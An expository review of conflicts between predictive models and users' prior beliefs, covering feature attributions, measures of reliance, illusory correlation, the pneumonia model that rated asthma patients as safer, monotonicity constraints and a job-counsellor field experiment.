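# When a predictive model contradicts what people believe: conflicts over features and the use of algorithmic advice

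## What it means for a model and its user to disagree about a feature

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a case, such as whether a borrower will repay, from patterns in past cases where the answer is known. Banks, hospitals, courts and government offices mostly use such models for advice and leave the decision to a person, who usually has views of their own. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, describe a European employment service where a model linked a college degree with a higher risk of long unemployment, while the counsellors believed a degree lowered that risk. Because the person makes the final decision, such a disagreement can lead them to reject a sound pattern or rely on a faulty one.

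The inputs of a model are its *features*, such as age, education, income or floor area. The outcome it estimates is the *label*. Developers train the model on past cases whose labels they know, and it then predicts labels for new cases. The *feature-label relation* is how the predicted outcome changes with a feature, in direction and size. In a credit model, for example, the predicted risk of default might fall by two percentage points for each extra year in the same job.

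A *prior belief* is what the decision-maker thought about a feature or an outcome before seeing the model's advice. It usually belongs to a larger *mental model*, a person's understanding of how features produce an outcome. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, give the example of an estate agent who imagines how the listing price of a flat would change if it had a balcony. Wan and colleagues expect mental models to be simple, with a few features that each only raise or only lower the outcome. A trained model can be more complex. Its predicted risk may rise with age up to forty and fall afterwards, or depend on age only for people without a degree. A single statement of how age relates to risk is therefore often an average over different cases.

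### Kinds of conflict

A *feature conflict* is a disagreement between a model and a person about the direction, size or relevance of a feature's effect. Conflicts over direction are the easiest to spot. For example, a loan officer expects low income to raise the risk of default, but in the model it lowers the risk. In a conflict over size, an estate agent might believe that a balcony adds 30,000 euros to the price of a flat, while the model's figure is 10,000. To illustrate a conflict over relevance, Bauer and colleagues imagine a loan officer who learns that a credit model relies strongly on how applicants charge their smartphones. Few loan officers would expect phone charging to affect credit risk in either direction, because they believe it has nothing to do with credit.

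An *output conflict* is a disagreement about the prediction itself, whatever the reasons for it. It can occur without any feature conflict. An agent who agrees with all of a pricing model's feature-label relations may still reject its price after seeing damp in the bathroom, which no feature records. A feature conflict can also exist when the predictions match. An agent who thinks the model overvalues balconies and undervalues floor area may arrive at the same price for a particular flat because the differences cancel out. So a user's rejection of a prediction does not by itself show whether a feature conflict caused it.

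People also object to features that they agree are predictive. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss a hypothetical employer whose model ranks applicants by musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. Someone can fully accept the correlation with performance and still think an employer should not hire on it. More data would not change that person's mind, and should not, because the dispute is about fairness. This is not a feature conflict, but the two are easy to confuse in practice because "that shouldn't matter" can mean either "that doesn't predict anything" or "that is no ground for treating people differently".

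### Associations, causes and who is right

A standard predictive model learns associations between feature values and labels. People's beliefs about the same features are usually causal, meaning they concern what would happen to the outcome if the feature changed. Wan and colleagues argue that users tend to read a model's output causally too, so that someone who sees a series of loan predictions concludes that, according to the model, longer job tenure *leads to* fewer defaults.

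A made-up city shows how much the quantities can differ. In the centre, a flat costs 300,000 euros without a balcony and 310,000 with one. On the outskirts, the prices are 200,000 and 210,000. Only 20 flats in 100 have a balcony in the old centre, compared with 80 in 100 in the newer outskirts. Averaged over the whole city, flats with a balcony cost 230,000 euros and flats without one cost 280,000. A model that lacks a feature for location will therefore subtract about 50,000 euros for a balcony, and an agent who believes that a balcony adds 10,000 will think the model is badly wrong.

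The model and the agent are both right. The model's figure is the average price difference between flats with and without balconies, and the agent's figure is how much adding a balcony would change a flat's price. Similarly, a hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die because those patients got faster and closer care. An owner deciding whether to add a balcony needs the agent's figure. The model's figure would be enough to price an existing flat if its location were unknown, but the agent knows the address and so should override the model. If the model is given the location too, its balcony figure becomes plus 10,000, the same as the agent's, because the relation between a feature and the label depends on which other features the model includes.

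In other conflicts, one side is wrong. A model can learn a chance pattern in its training data, or one that held when the data were collected but no longer does, and a person can hold a belief that was never true. These cases all look alike in a single conflict, because each time the feature's reported direction differs from the one the person expected.

### Too complex to follow, or clear and strange

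Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about machine learning that critics often conflate. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can inspect them in practice. The test is whether a person could run the model in their head, which is harder when the model has many variables or when its relations are curved, change direction or jump suddenly. A model is *nonintuitive* when a person can see the relation but cannot find a sensible explanation for it. One of their examples is a reported finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs.

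Selbst and Barocas chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because they mean relations about which people have no intuition, not relations that are the opposite of what people expect. In the terms above, a conflict of direction is counterintuitive, and the phone-charging case is close to nonintuitive. The difference affects whether a user can judge the model's result. A doctor who knows how asthma affects the lungs can challenge a strange result about asthma. In Selbst and Barocas's hypothetical, the pneumonia model depends on a diagnosis of skin cancer, and the doctor would have no good reason to accept or reject that relation.

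Describing the rules helps when a model is inscrutable, but a user who faces a nonintuitive relation already has the rule and wants to know why it holds. Selbst and Barocas think the answer has to come from records of how the developers built the model and where the data came from. Without such an answer, the computer scientists they discuss leave a strange relation in the model unless it is obviously wrong, while the legal scholars take it out unless someone can justify it.

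A common proposal is to allow models to use only causal relations, because "mere correlation" is said to make them strange. Selbst and Barocas reply that true causes of human behaviour can be as surprising as any correlation, and that people really object to correlations without a familiar causal story. Such stories are also easy to invent. In a well-known demonstration, a program trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs. The explanation that wolves live in snowy places is immediately convincing. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and concluded that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

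### How a user gets to see what a feature does

A user who sees only the predicted price, an *opaque prediction*, can notice an output conflict but has to guess its cause. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a share of one prediction. The two common methods, LIME and SHAP, can explain almost any kind of model without access to its inner workings.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a model's behavior near a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The terms of that formula serve as the explanation.

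*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the average prediction over all cases, reveals the features of one case one at a time, and assigns each feature the resulting change in the expected prediction. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value in this case and its average value.

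Take a pricing model that does know about location:

price = 40,000 + 3,000 × floor area in m² + 10,000 if there is a balcony − 10,000 × distance from the centre in km

Suppose the average flat has 70 m² and lies 5 km out, and 60% of flats have a balcony. The average prediction is then 206,000 euros. For a flat of 80 m², without a balcony, 4 km from the centre, the model predicts 240,000, and SHAP divides the difference of 34,000 like this:

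| Feature | This flat | Average | Coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 m² | 70 m² | +3,000 per m² | +30,000 |
| Balcony | none | 0.6 | +10,000 | −6,000 |
| Distance | 4 km | 5 km | −10,000 per km | +10,000 |

The balcony line shows −6,000 although a balcony is worth 10,000 in this model, because SHAP compares the flat with an average that already includes some balconies. The distance line is more misleading. A user who reads "distance: +10,000" could easily conclude that remoteness raises the price, when in the model it lowers the price and this flat is closer in than most. The user would then see a feature conflict that does not exist. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews research on such misreadings and reports that people turn explanations of single cases into general beliefs about the model, and that their prior beliefs shape what they take from an explanation.

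When features interact, SHAP's result depends on the order in which it reveals them, so it averages over all orders. For example, a model might add 20,000 euros only if a flat is on a high floor and the building has a lift, with each true of half the flats, independently. The average bonus is then 5,000 euros. For a flat with both features, revealing the lift first raises the expected bonus from 5,000 to 10,000, and revealing the floor then raises it to 20,000. In the other order, the floor adds 5,000 and the lift adds 10,000. SHAP therefore credits each feature with 7,500 euros, although no change to the flat's floor or lift would change the prediction by that amount.

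Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among features meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions, so the two methods can give somewhat different shares for the same case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a rule for what the model predicts when some features are unknown, and that the choice of rule has its own consequences. Suppose a model uses floor area and ignores the number of rooms. If the rule uses known features to estimate unknown ones, learning that a flat has five rooms raises its expected area, and the number of rooms receives a share. If the rule treats features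 as independent, the number of rooms receives zero. A user who complains that the number of rooms should not matter may therefore disagree with the explanation method rather than the model.

### Measuring reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards the model, and *reliance* is their behaviour, specifically how far their final decision follows its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that the two can differ, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust, and sometimes express high trust in one merely because it agrees with them.

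The simplest measure counts *overrides*, final decisions that replace the model's recommendation. The agreement fraction is the opposite measure, the share of final decisions that match the advice. But a user who never looked at the advice would still match it often, so most recent experiments ask for a decision both before and after the advice. Researchers can then compute a switch fraction, the share of decisions that the user changed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance more narrowly, as the probability of following the model when its recommendation differs from the user's own decision. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is *weight on advice*, the distance the user moved divided by the distance from their first estimate to the advice. An agent who first says 200,000 euros, sees the model's 240,000 and settles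 on 210,000 has put a weight of 0.25 on the advice.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, initially disagrees with the model on 20 of them, and switches to the model's answer on 5 of those 20. The agreement fraction is 85%, which suggests heavy reliance, but reliance as Guo and colleagues define it is only 25% (5 of 20).

These figures don't show whether the switches were wise. Suppose the model was right in 12 of the 20 disputed cases and the user in the other 8, and that 4 of the 5 switches were to correct advice. The user ends up right in 11 cases, compared with 8 if they had never switched and 12 if they had always followed the model. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the best result the available information allows into a loss from following the model too rarely or too often and a loss from following it in the wrong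 cases. If that information were enough to tell the cases apart, the best result would be 20, or 13 with only five switches. The user therefore lost seven cases by switching too rarely and two by switching in the wrong cases.

Much of this evidence comes from people with little stake in the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. This is a particular limitation for questions about prior beliefs, because a crowd worker guessing about strangers has few strong beliefs for a model to contradict.

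### Expectations and the correlations people see

Psychologists have had reason since the 1960s to doubt that professionals' beliefs about features come from experience, as most professionals would say they do. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the classic study, which Loren and Jean Chapman published in 1967, of the Draw-a-Person test, in which clinicians inferred personality from a patient's drawing of a human figure. Among the clinicians the Chapmans asked, 91% reported that unusual eyes tend to go with suspiciousness and 82% that a large head goes with intelligence, although many earlier studies had failed to find these links. The Chapmans then gave students drawings with symptom statements attached at random, and the students reported the same links even though the data contained none of them.

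In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) had participants study 40 handwriting samples, each paired with an invented personality profile, and then rate how strongly features of the writing went with traits. When the pairings were random, participants still reported the links that handbooks of handwriting analysis claim, such as rising lines with optimism. In a second experiment, King and Koehler built in correlations between .95 and .98, some in the expected direction and some against it. When small writing went with modesty, as people expect, the average rating was 1.83 on a scale up to 4. When it went just as reliably with egotism, participants still noticed the direction, but the average rating was only 0.55. For one pair, participants got the direction wrong and reported that fast writers were impulsive, though almost all the fast writers they had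 seen were cautious.

Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik, who compared many such experiments in 1984, concluded that people judge correlations well only when they have no relevant expectation or their expectation happens to match the data. This is partly because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to give evidence more weight because it agrees with what one already believes. To judge whether a degree protects against long unemployment, a counsellor would need four counts: graduates who found work quickly, graduates who did not, and the same for non-graduates. But cases that fit the expectation are easier to notice and remember. Training does not reliably prevent such errors. Watts and colleagues cite a study of a personality questionnaire in which undergraduates reported non-existent links for six out of ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported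 them for nine.

These experiments used false beliefs, or data rigged against the belief, so they cannot show how often a working doctor's or counsellor's beliefs are false. A belief that rests on a known mechanism may well deserve more weight than a pattern in a few hundred records. But the experiments do undermine the idea that confidence, or agreement among colleagues, is good evidence that a belief came from observed cases.

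### How much trust a contradiction should cost

Losing trust in a model after a feature conflict can be rational rather than biased. A small calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows why.

A user is 90% sure that a feature raises the outcome, and 70% sure that the model is reliable. A reliable model always reports the true direction. An unreliable one reports a direction at random, "raises" or "lowers" with equal chance. If the user treats the two questions as independent, multiplying the probabilities gives every possible combination:

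| True direction | Model | Reports "raises" | Reports "lowers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises | reliable | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0 |
| Raises | unreliable | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Lowers | reliable | 0 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Lowers | unreliable | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Total | | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Suppose the model reports "lowers". Only the last column is now possible, and its entries add up to 0.22. The feature truly raises the outcome in 0.135 of that, so the user's belief should fall from 90% to 0.135 / 0.22, about 61%. The model is reliable in 0.07 of it, so trust should fall from 70% to 0.07 / 0.22, about 32%. If the model had reported "raises", trust would have risen to 0.63 / 0.78, about 81%, and the belief to about 98%.

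So a perfectly rational user loses more than half of their trust after one contradiction but gains only 11 points from a confirmation. This difference is not a sign of prejudice, because the user expected a confirmation with a probability of 78%, and a surprising report is more informative. The possible loss and gain cancel exactly when each is weighted by its probability.

By the same arithmetic, a user who discards all of the model's advice after one conflict has overreacted. At 32% trust, the model's next report about a different feature still has a 66% chance of being correct (32% from reliability, plus half of the remaining 68% from luck). If the user has no opinion about that feature, following the model is still better than guessing.

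The result also depends on whether the user's 90% confidence is well calibrated. If beliefs that this user holds with 90% confidence turn out to be true only 60% of the time, as the handwriting experiments suggest can happen, then the calculation should use 60%, and trust should fall only from 70% to about 65%. A user who is overconfident about the feature will therefore distrust the model more than is warranted. And if the model's figure is an association while the user's belief is about a cause, as with the balconies, the two may not conflict, and the user then has no reason to trust the model less.

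## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as safer

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The doctors wanted to admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. One of the models linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors expect the opposite, because asthma narrows the airways of someone whose lungs are already infected.

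### A rule that was true in the records

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of them died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model to predict death in hospital from 46 features chosen by clinical experts, including age, asthma, blood pressure and the results of blood tests and X-rays. They trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Because doctors would use a model to choose whom to send home, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Fewer than 1.5% of the 30% each model rated safest had died.

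One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the training data for if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used it to show why accuracy alone is a poor goal for this task. When both kinds of error counted equally, the program classified 90% of the patients correctly, but only because it called nearly everyone low-risk. When a wrong "low risk" counted 30 times as much as a wrong "high risk", it put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group, of whom 15 died. This met the doctors' target of a 1% death rate, although accuracy fell to 45%.

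*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found pneumonia patients with asthma less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, but neither of the papers discussed above includes this finding. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In a lecture, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

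Caruana and colleagues do not give figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and none of the 46 features records treatment, so the models' data cannot confirm the explanation. It is medically plausible, but the story about wolves and snow was plausible too. The two reasons also have different implications for triage, the decision about who needs hospital care. If asthma patients do well because of intensive care, they lose that advantage when a doctor sends them home, but they would keep some of it if they do well because they arrive early with a milder infection.

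### How treatment reverses the sign

A made-up hospital shows how this can happen. Without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of patients without it. Intensive care cuts both risks by 70%, to 6% and 3%. Doctors send 90% of asthma patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others. For 1,000 patients of each kind, the deaths are:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
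|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| No asthma | 3 of 100 (3%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 93 of 1,000 (9.3%) |

Asthma doubles the risk of death under either kind of care, yet asthma patients die less often overall. A model without a feature for treatment can learn only the overall figures. With these death rates, asthma looks protective whenever doctors send more than about 76% of asthma patients to intensive care.

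Suppose the hospital now sends home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%, and that care at home is as good as ordinary care in hospital. All 1,000 asthma patients go home, and 200 of them die instead of 74. The prediction of 7.4% was correct only while doctors did not act on it. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, asthma will appear as a strong risk factor.

Testing the model on more of the old records would not reveal the danger, because those patients received the same treatment as the ones in the training data. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores *better* on such a test if it has learned the pattern. He considers the same model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual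 care, and 7.4% is the right number for that purpose.

Cooper and colleagues knew in 1997 that their data had this weakness. They stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but they ruled this out as unethical. Instead, they planned to use records that another study had already collected from both settings, and to predict each patient's outcome at home and in hospital separately.

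In the made-up hospital, that would mean using the figures for ordinary care, which would give the asthma patients the correct predicted risk of 20%. But the method works only if the patients under each kind of care differ only in their recorded features. Real doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so a model could easily make intensive care look deadly.

In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on the other study's records, which covered 2,287 patients at five institutions, some treated in hospital and some at home. Because decisions about where to treat a patient depend on more than the risk of death, they broadened the label to cover severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock, as well as death within 30 days. This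 change also affects the asthma problem. A patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure now counts as a bad outcome, though one admitted only as a precaution because of asthma still counts as a good one.

### Why the group gave up its most accurate models

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks reached 0.86 on one of the project's data sets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. On the 14,199 patients, the networks led by only about 0.02.

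The group still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they worried that the networks had learned other patterns they could not see. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are. Logistic regression had also linked asthma to lower risk, but the researchers could find that weight and change it.

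Later work on the same 14,199 patients suggests they were right to worry. A model that Caruana and colleagues could inspect linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from AAAS, reports the same pattern for heart disease. The researchers now believe the old neural network had also learned to link chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about either.

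### One curve per feature

The model that exposed these patterns was a *generalised additive model*. It has a separate curve for each feature. To make a prediction, it takes the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights up:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. In logistic regression every *f* is a straight line, but in this model each *f* can bend or jump.

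A death rate of 10% corresponds to baseline log-odds of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the log-odds, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old whose fever adds exactly 1 has log-odds of about −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. If temperature added nothing, the risk would be 14%.

Caruana and colleagues used an extended version that adds terms for some pairs of features, shown as coloured maps. Their pneumonia model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to inspect. On this task, the readable model was no less accurate than the random forest.

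A doctor looking through the graphs will see that the one for asthma shows risk falling when it should rise. The graph shows the model's actual calculation for every value of the feature, so a reader is less likely to get the direction wrong than with a SHAP value such as "distance: +10,000".

Many of the odd curve shapes that Caruana and colleagues found were related to hospitals and their records. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored normal values as zero, together with missing ones. Risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. The researchers suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently.

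This kind of inspection becomes harder as models grow. A second model in the same paper, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting them by importance. They also suggest sorting by the largest effect a term can have on any single patient, because a dangerous term that matters only for a rare condition adds little to the model's overall accuracy and could rank low in importance.

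### Repairing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues offer two ways to repair a bad term. Someone editing the model can set it to zero, so that asthma has no effect on the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift predictions up or down overall.

In the made-up hospital, setting the asthma term to zero corrects less than a quarter of the error, even though it seems cautious. The model learned that asthma changes the log-odds by −0.25, while the true change under ordinary care is +0.81. With the term at zero, the model predicts a risk of about 8% for an asthma patient whose actual risk without intensive care is 20%. To redraw the term correctly, the editor needs the +0.81 figure, which cannot be worked out from the hospital's overall death rates and has to come from other data or a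 doctor's estimate.

Another repair is to delete the asthma column from the data and train the model again, which Caruana and colleagues list among the possible fixes for the neural networks. They also warn that retraining changes the curves of any remaining features that are correlated with the deleted one. Wheezing is likely to be correlated with asthma. Suppose that 80% of the asthma patients in the made-up hospital wheeze, compared with 20% of the others, and that wheezing itself has no effect on survival. In the data, 7.8% of wheezing patients died, compared with 8.9% of the rest. A model trained without the asthma column will therefore treat wheezing as protective and still give asthma patients who wheeze a risk score that is too low.

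An editor who changes only the asthma term and does not retrain the model avoids this problem, but the original training may already have spread asthma's effect over several features. One of the 46 features in the pneumonia data is the number of other diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the diseases it counts. Zeroing the asthma term therefore doesn't fully remove the diagnosis from the model, because asthma still adds to that count.

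### Forcing the expected direction

Developers can also prevent a feature from having an effect in the wrong direction before they train the model. A *monotonicity constraint* requires the predicted outcome to move only one way as a feature increases. Suppose death rates are 12%, 10% and 14% in equally sized groups of patients with three, four and five other diseases, and the constraint is that predicted risk may never fall as the number of diseases rises. The closest permitted fit is 11%, 11% and 14%, which removes the dip as if it were due to chance.

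In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich recommend such constraints when data are scarce. With few cases, many models fit about equally well, and expert knowledge can exclude some of them.

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) tested the idea on screening for early dementia. The features were age, sex, years of education and answers to two standard tests of memory and orientation. The rule learner produced short lists of rules, and some of the rules were absurd. One classified a patient as *normal* if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

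Such rules arise because the program builds each rule one condition at a time. After the first condition or two, only a few training patients remain, so the program may choose the next condition based on a chance pattern among them. Pazzani and colleagues changed the program to skip any condition that contradicted the expected direction. For example, a rule for identifying normal patients could require that someone had made fewer than a certain number of errors, but not that they had made more.

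Pazzani and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 random splits of the data, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. Without constraints, an average list had 4.65 conditions, and 2.13 of them used a feature in the wrong direction. The constraints removed all of these, and accuracy was 90.7% with them and 90.6% without. When the researchers reversed every constraint, so that the program had to treat dementia as less likely with age, for instance, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. On this task, high accuracy was therefore almost no evidence that a model's relations between features and labels made sense.

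In the dementia data, the conflicts came largely from chance, and the constraints removed them without hurting performance. The asthma pattern came from how hospitals treated patients, so more data of the same kind would only have confirmed it. A constraint would also have done little to fix it. When asthma patients in the data die less often but the model isn't allowed to let asthma lower the risk, the best fit usually gives asthma no effect. This is much the same as setting the asthma term to zero, and because the constraint applies during training, the model can again attribute the lower risk to wheezing.

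### Whether experts would use the rules

Pazzani and colleagues then asked two neurologists to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow particular lists of rules when screening patients. Each neurologist rated 32 lists, on separate sheets of paper and in random order. The researchers had generated the lists from random samples of 200 patients, 16 with constraints and 16 without.

| | Lists without constraints | Lists with constraints |
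|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists preferred the constrained lists by more than two points. The number of wrong-way conditions predicted their ratings better than the length of the list did. For Neurologist 2, the ratings had an absolute correlation of 0.62 with the number of wrong-way conditions and 0.02 with the total number of conditions. These results count against equating short rules with comprehensible ones, as many computer scientists did at the time.

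However, two people are a very small sample, and Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its goal was comprehensible rules. Neurologist 2 did not know the goal, so those ratings are better evidence. Removing the contradictions made the rules less objectionable to Neurologist 2, but a rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal.

A follow-up by Pazzani and colleagues, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others on both sets, and the experts were on average more willing to use them. Pazzani reports a similar result for linear formulas in *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*. People noticed when a weight had the wrong sign, and they preferred formulas from a method that constrained the signs.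 Those formulas predicted about as well as the others.

These studies measured what people said they would be willing to use, but did not test whether the experts would have made better decisions with the rules they preferred.

### Should a model have to agree with experts?

The dementia study supports a limited argument for models that agree with what doctors know. If two models predict equally well and only one contradicts that knowledge, there is little reason to choose the contradictory one, and doctors are less likely to use it. The asthma case supports intervention for a different reason, because patients would have died if a hospital had acted on the contradictory prediction.

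The main objection is that experts are sometimes wrong, and a model constrained to match their beliefs can't reveal their mistakes. The clinicians who linked large heads in drawings with intelligence would have insisted on a constraint that enforced this link. Even a sound belief can be too simple. Most doctors would accept that the risk of dying from pneumonia rises with age, and in the pneumonia model it does for patients without cancer. For patients with cancer, the predicted risk is highest among the youngest and then declines, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Requiring risk to rise with age for all patients would remove this pattern from the model.

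If the explanation is right, the asthma pattern is also evidence that early, aggressive treatment saves lives, and a hospital might ask which other patients would benefit from it. Deleting the asthma term makes the triage model safer but removes that evidence, unless someone keeps the original model as well.

Pazzani and colleagues would have tolerated contradictions if accuracy had required them, and they thought some could lead to new research. They planned a softer constraint that would allow a condition to contradict the expected direction only if no sufficiently informative condition matched it. This would filter out most chance patterns but let the asthma rule through, because that pattern was strong and real. Caruana and colleagues wanted people to investigate before editing the model. They suspected that the chest-pain and lung-disease terms had the same origin as the asthma term,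 but proposed to edit them only if further work confirmed this.

Researchers cannot use old records to tell whether an edit has improved a triage model, because correcting the asthma term would make the model's predictions for those records less accurate. Cooper and colleagues described a suitable test in 1997. Researchers would randomly give only some doctors access to the model, then compare how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. The doctors would still decide where to treat each patient, so nobody would be sent home at random.

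## Job counsellors and the college degree that raised predicted risk

Wan and colleagues measured whether a feature conflict changed the decisions that professionals made in their daily work, which none of the pneumonia and dementia studies did. Their field experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment service in the European Union. They do not name the country, but the screens they reproduce are in Portuguese, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes what is evidently the same tool at the IEFP, Portugal's national employment agency.

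### The experiment

Unemployed people must register with the service to receive benefits. A counsellor reviews each case and must rate the person's risk of *long-term unemployment* (a year or more of involuntary unemployment) as low, medium or high. Counsellors also decide what help the person gets, such as retraining or a course in job search.

The researchers gave the counsellors a new model to advise them on this rating. They trained it with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. The model used 95 features, 89 about the person and six about the job centre, according to Wan, Belo and Zejnilović's *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

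The researchers randomly chose three of the six participating job centres to receive explanations. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw only the model's probability and its rating of low, medium or high risk. The 79 counsellors in the chosen centres also saw a SHAP explanation that listed six features. For a high rating, it listed only the features that raised the predicted risk most, and for a low rating, only those that lowered it most. For a medium rating, it listed three of each.

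Each counsellor could keep or override the model's rating, and then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on which jobseekers had stayed unemployed for a year.

The first analysis of the results, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that the explanations slightly raised confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. But an average over all cases can hide harm in some of them, and Wan and colleagues later looked for cases where the explanation clashed with the counsellors' beliefs.

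### Inferring beliefs from overrides

Nobody had asked the counsellors what they believed, so Wan and colleagues worked it out from the overrides. They used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only a few features. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃| + …)

Every nonzero coefficient adds to the second term, so features that barely improve the prediction get a coefficient of exactly zero. A larger λ removes more features. The researchers set λ by cross-validation, fitting the formula to nine tenths of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until each tenth had been used once for testing.

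They ran two such regressions on the centres without explanations. One predicted the model's rating from the features of the unemployed person. The other predicted whether the counsellor would lower the model's rating, keep it or raise it. Each kept nine features, and these are the coefficients for some of them:

| Feature | Model predicts long-term unemployment | Counsellor lowers the rating | Counsellor raises the rating |
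|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | +0.127 | +0.464 | −0.389 |
| Receives a minimum-income benefit | +1.163 | not kept | not kept |
| Older than 56 | +0.518 | not kept | not kept |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | +0.347 | not kept | not kept |
| Has a personal employment plan | not kept | +0.196 | −0.065 |
| Was a student before registering | not kept | +0.099 | −0.037 |

Only age and the college degree appear in both regressions, and age had almost no effect on overrides. The degree had a small effect on the model's predictions but the largest effect of any feature on the overrides. It multiplied by about 1.7 the odds that a counsellor would lower a rating rather than keep it. Wan and colleagues conclude that a degree raised the model's predicted risk, while the counsellors collectively believed it lowered the risk.

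The data do not establish the second half of that conclusion. An override shows only how the counsellor's view differs from the model's rating. A counsellor who thinks a degree makes no difference, or even raises the risk a little, will still lower the rating if the model seems to have raised it too much. The conflict would then be over whether the degree matters or how much, not over whether it raises or lowers risk.

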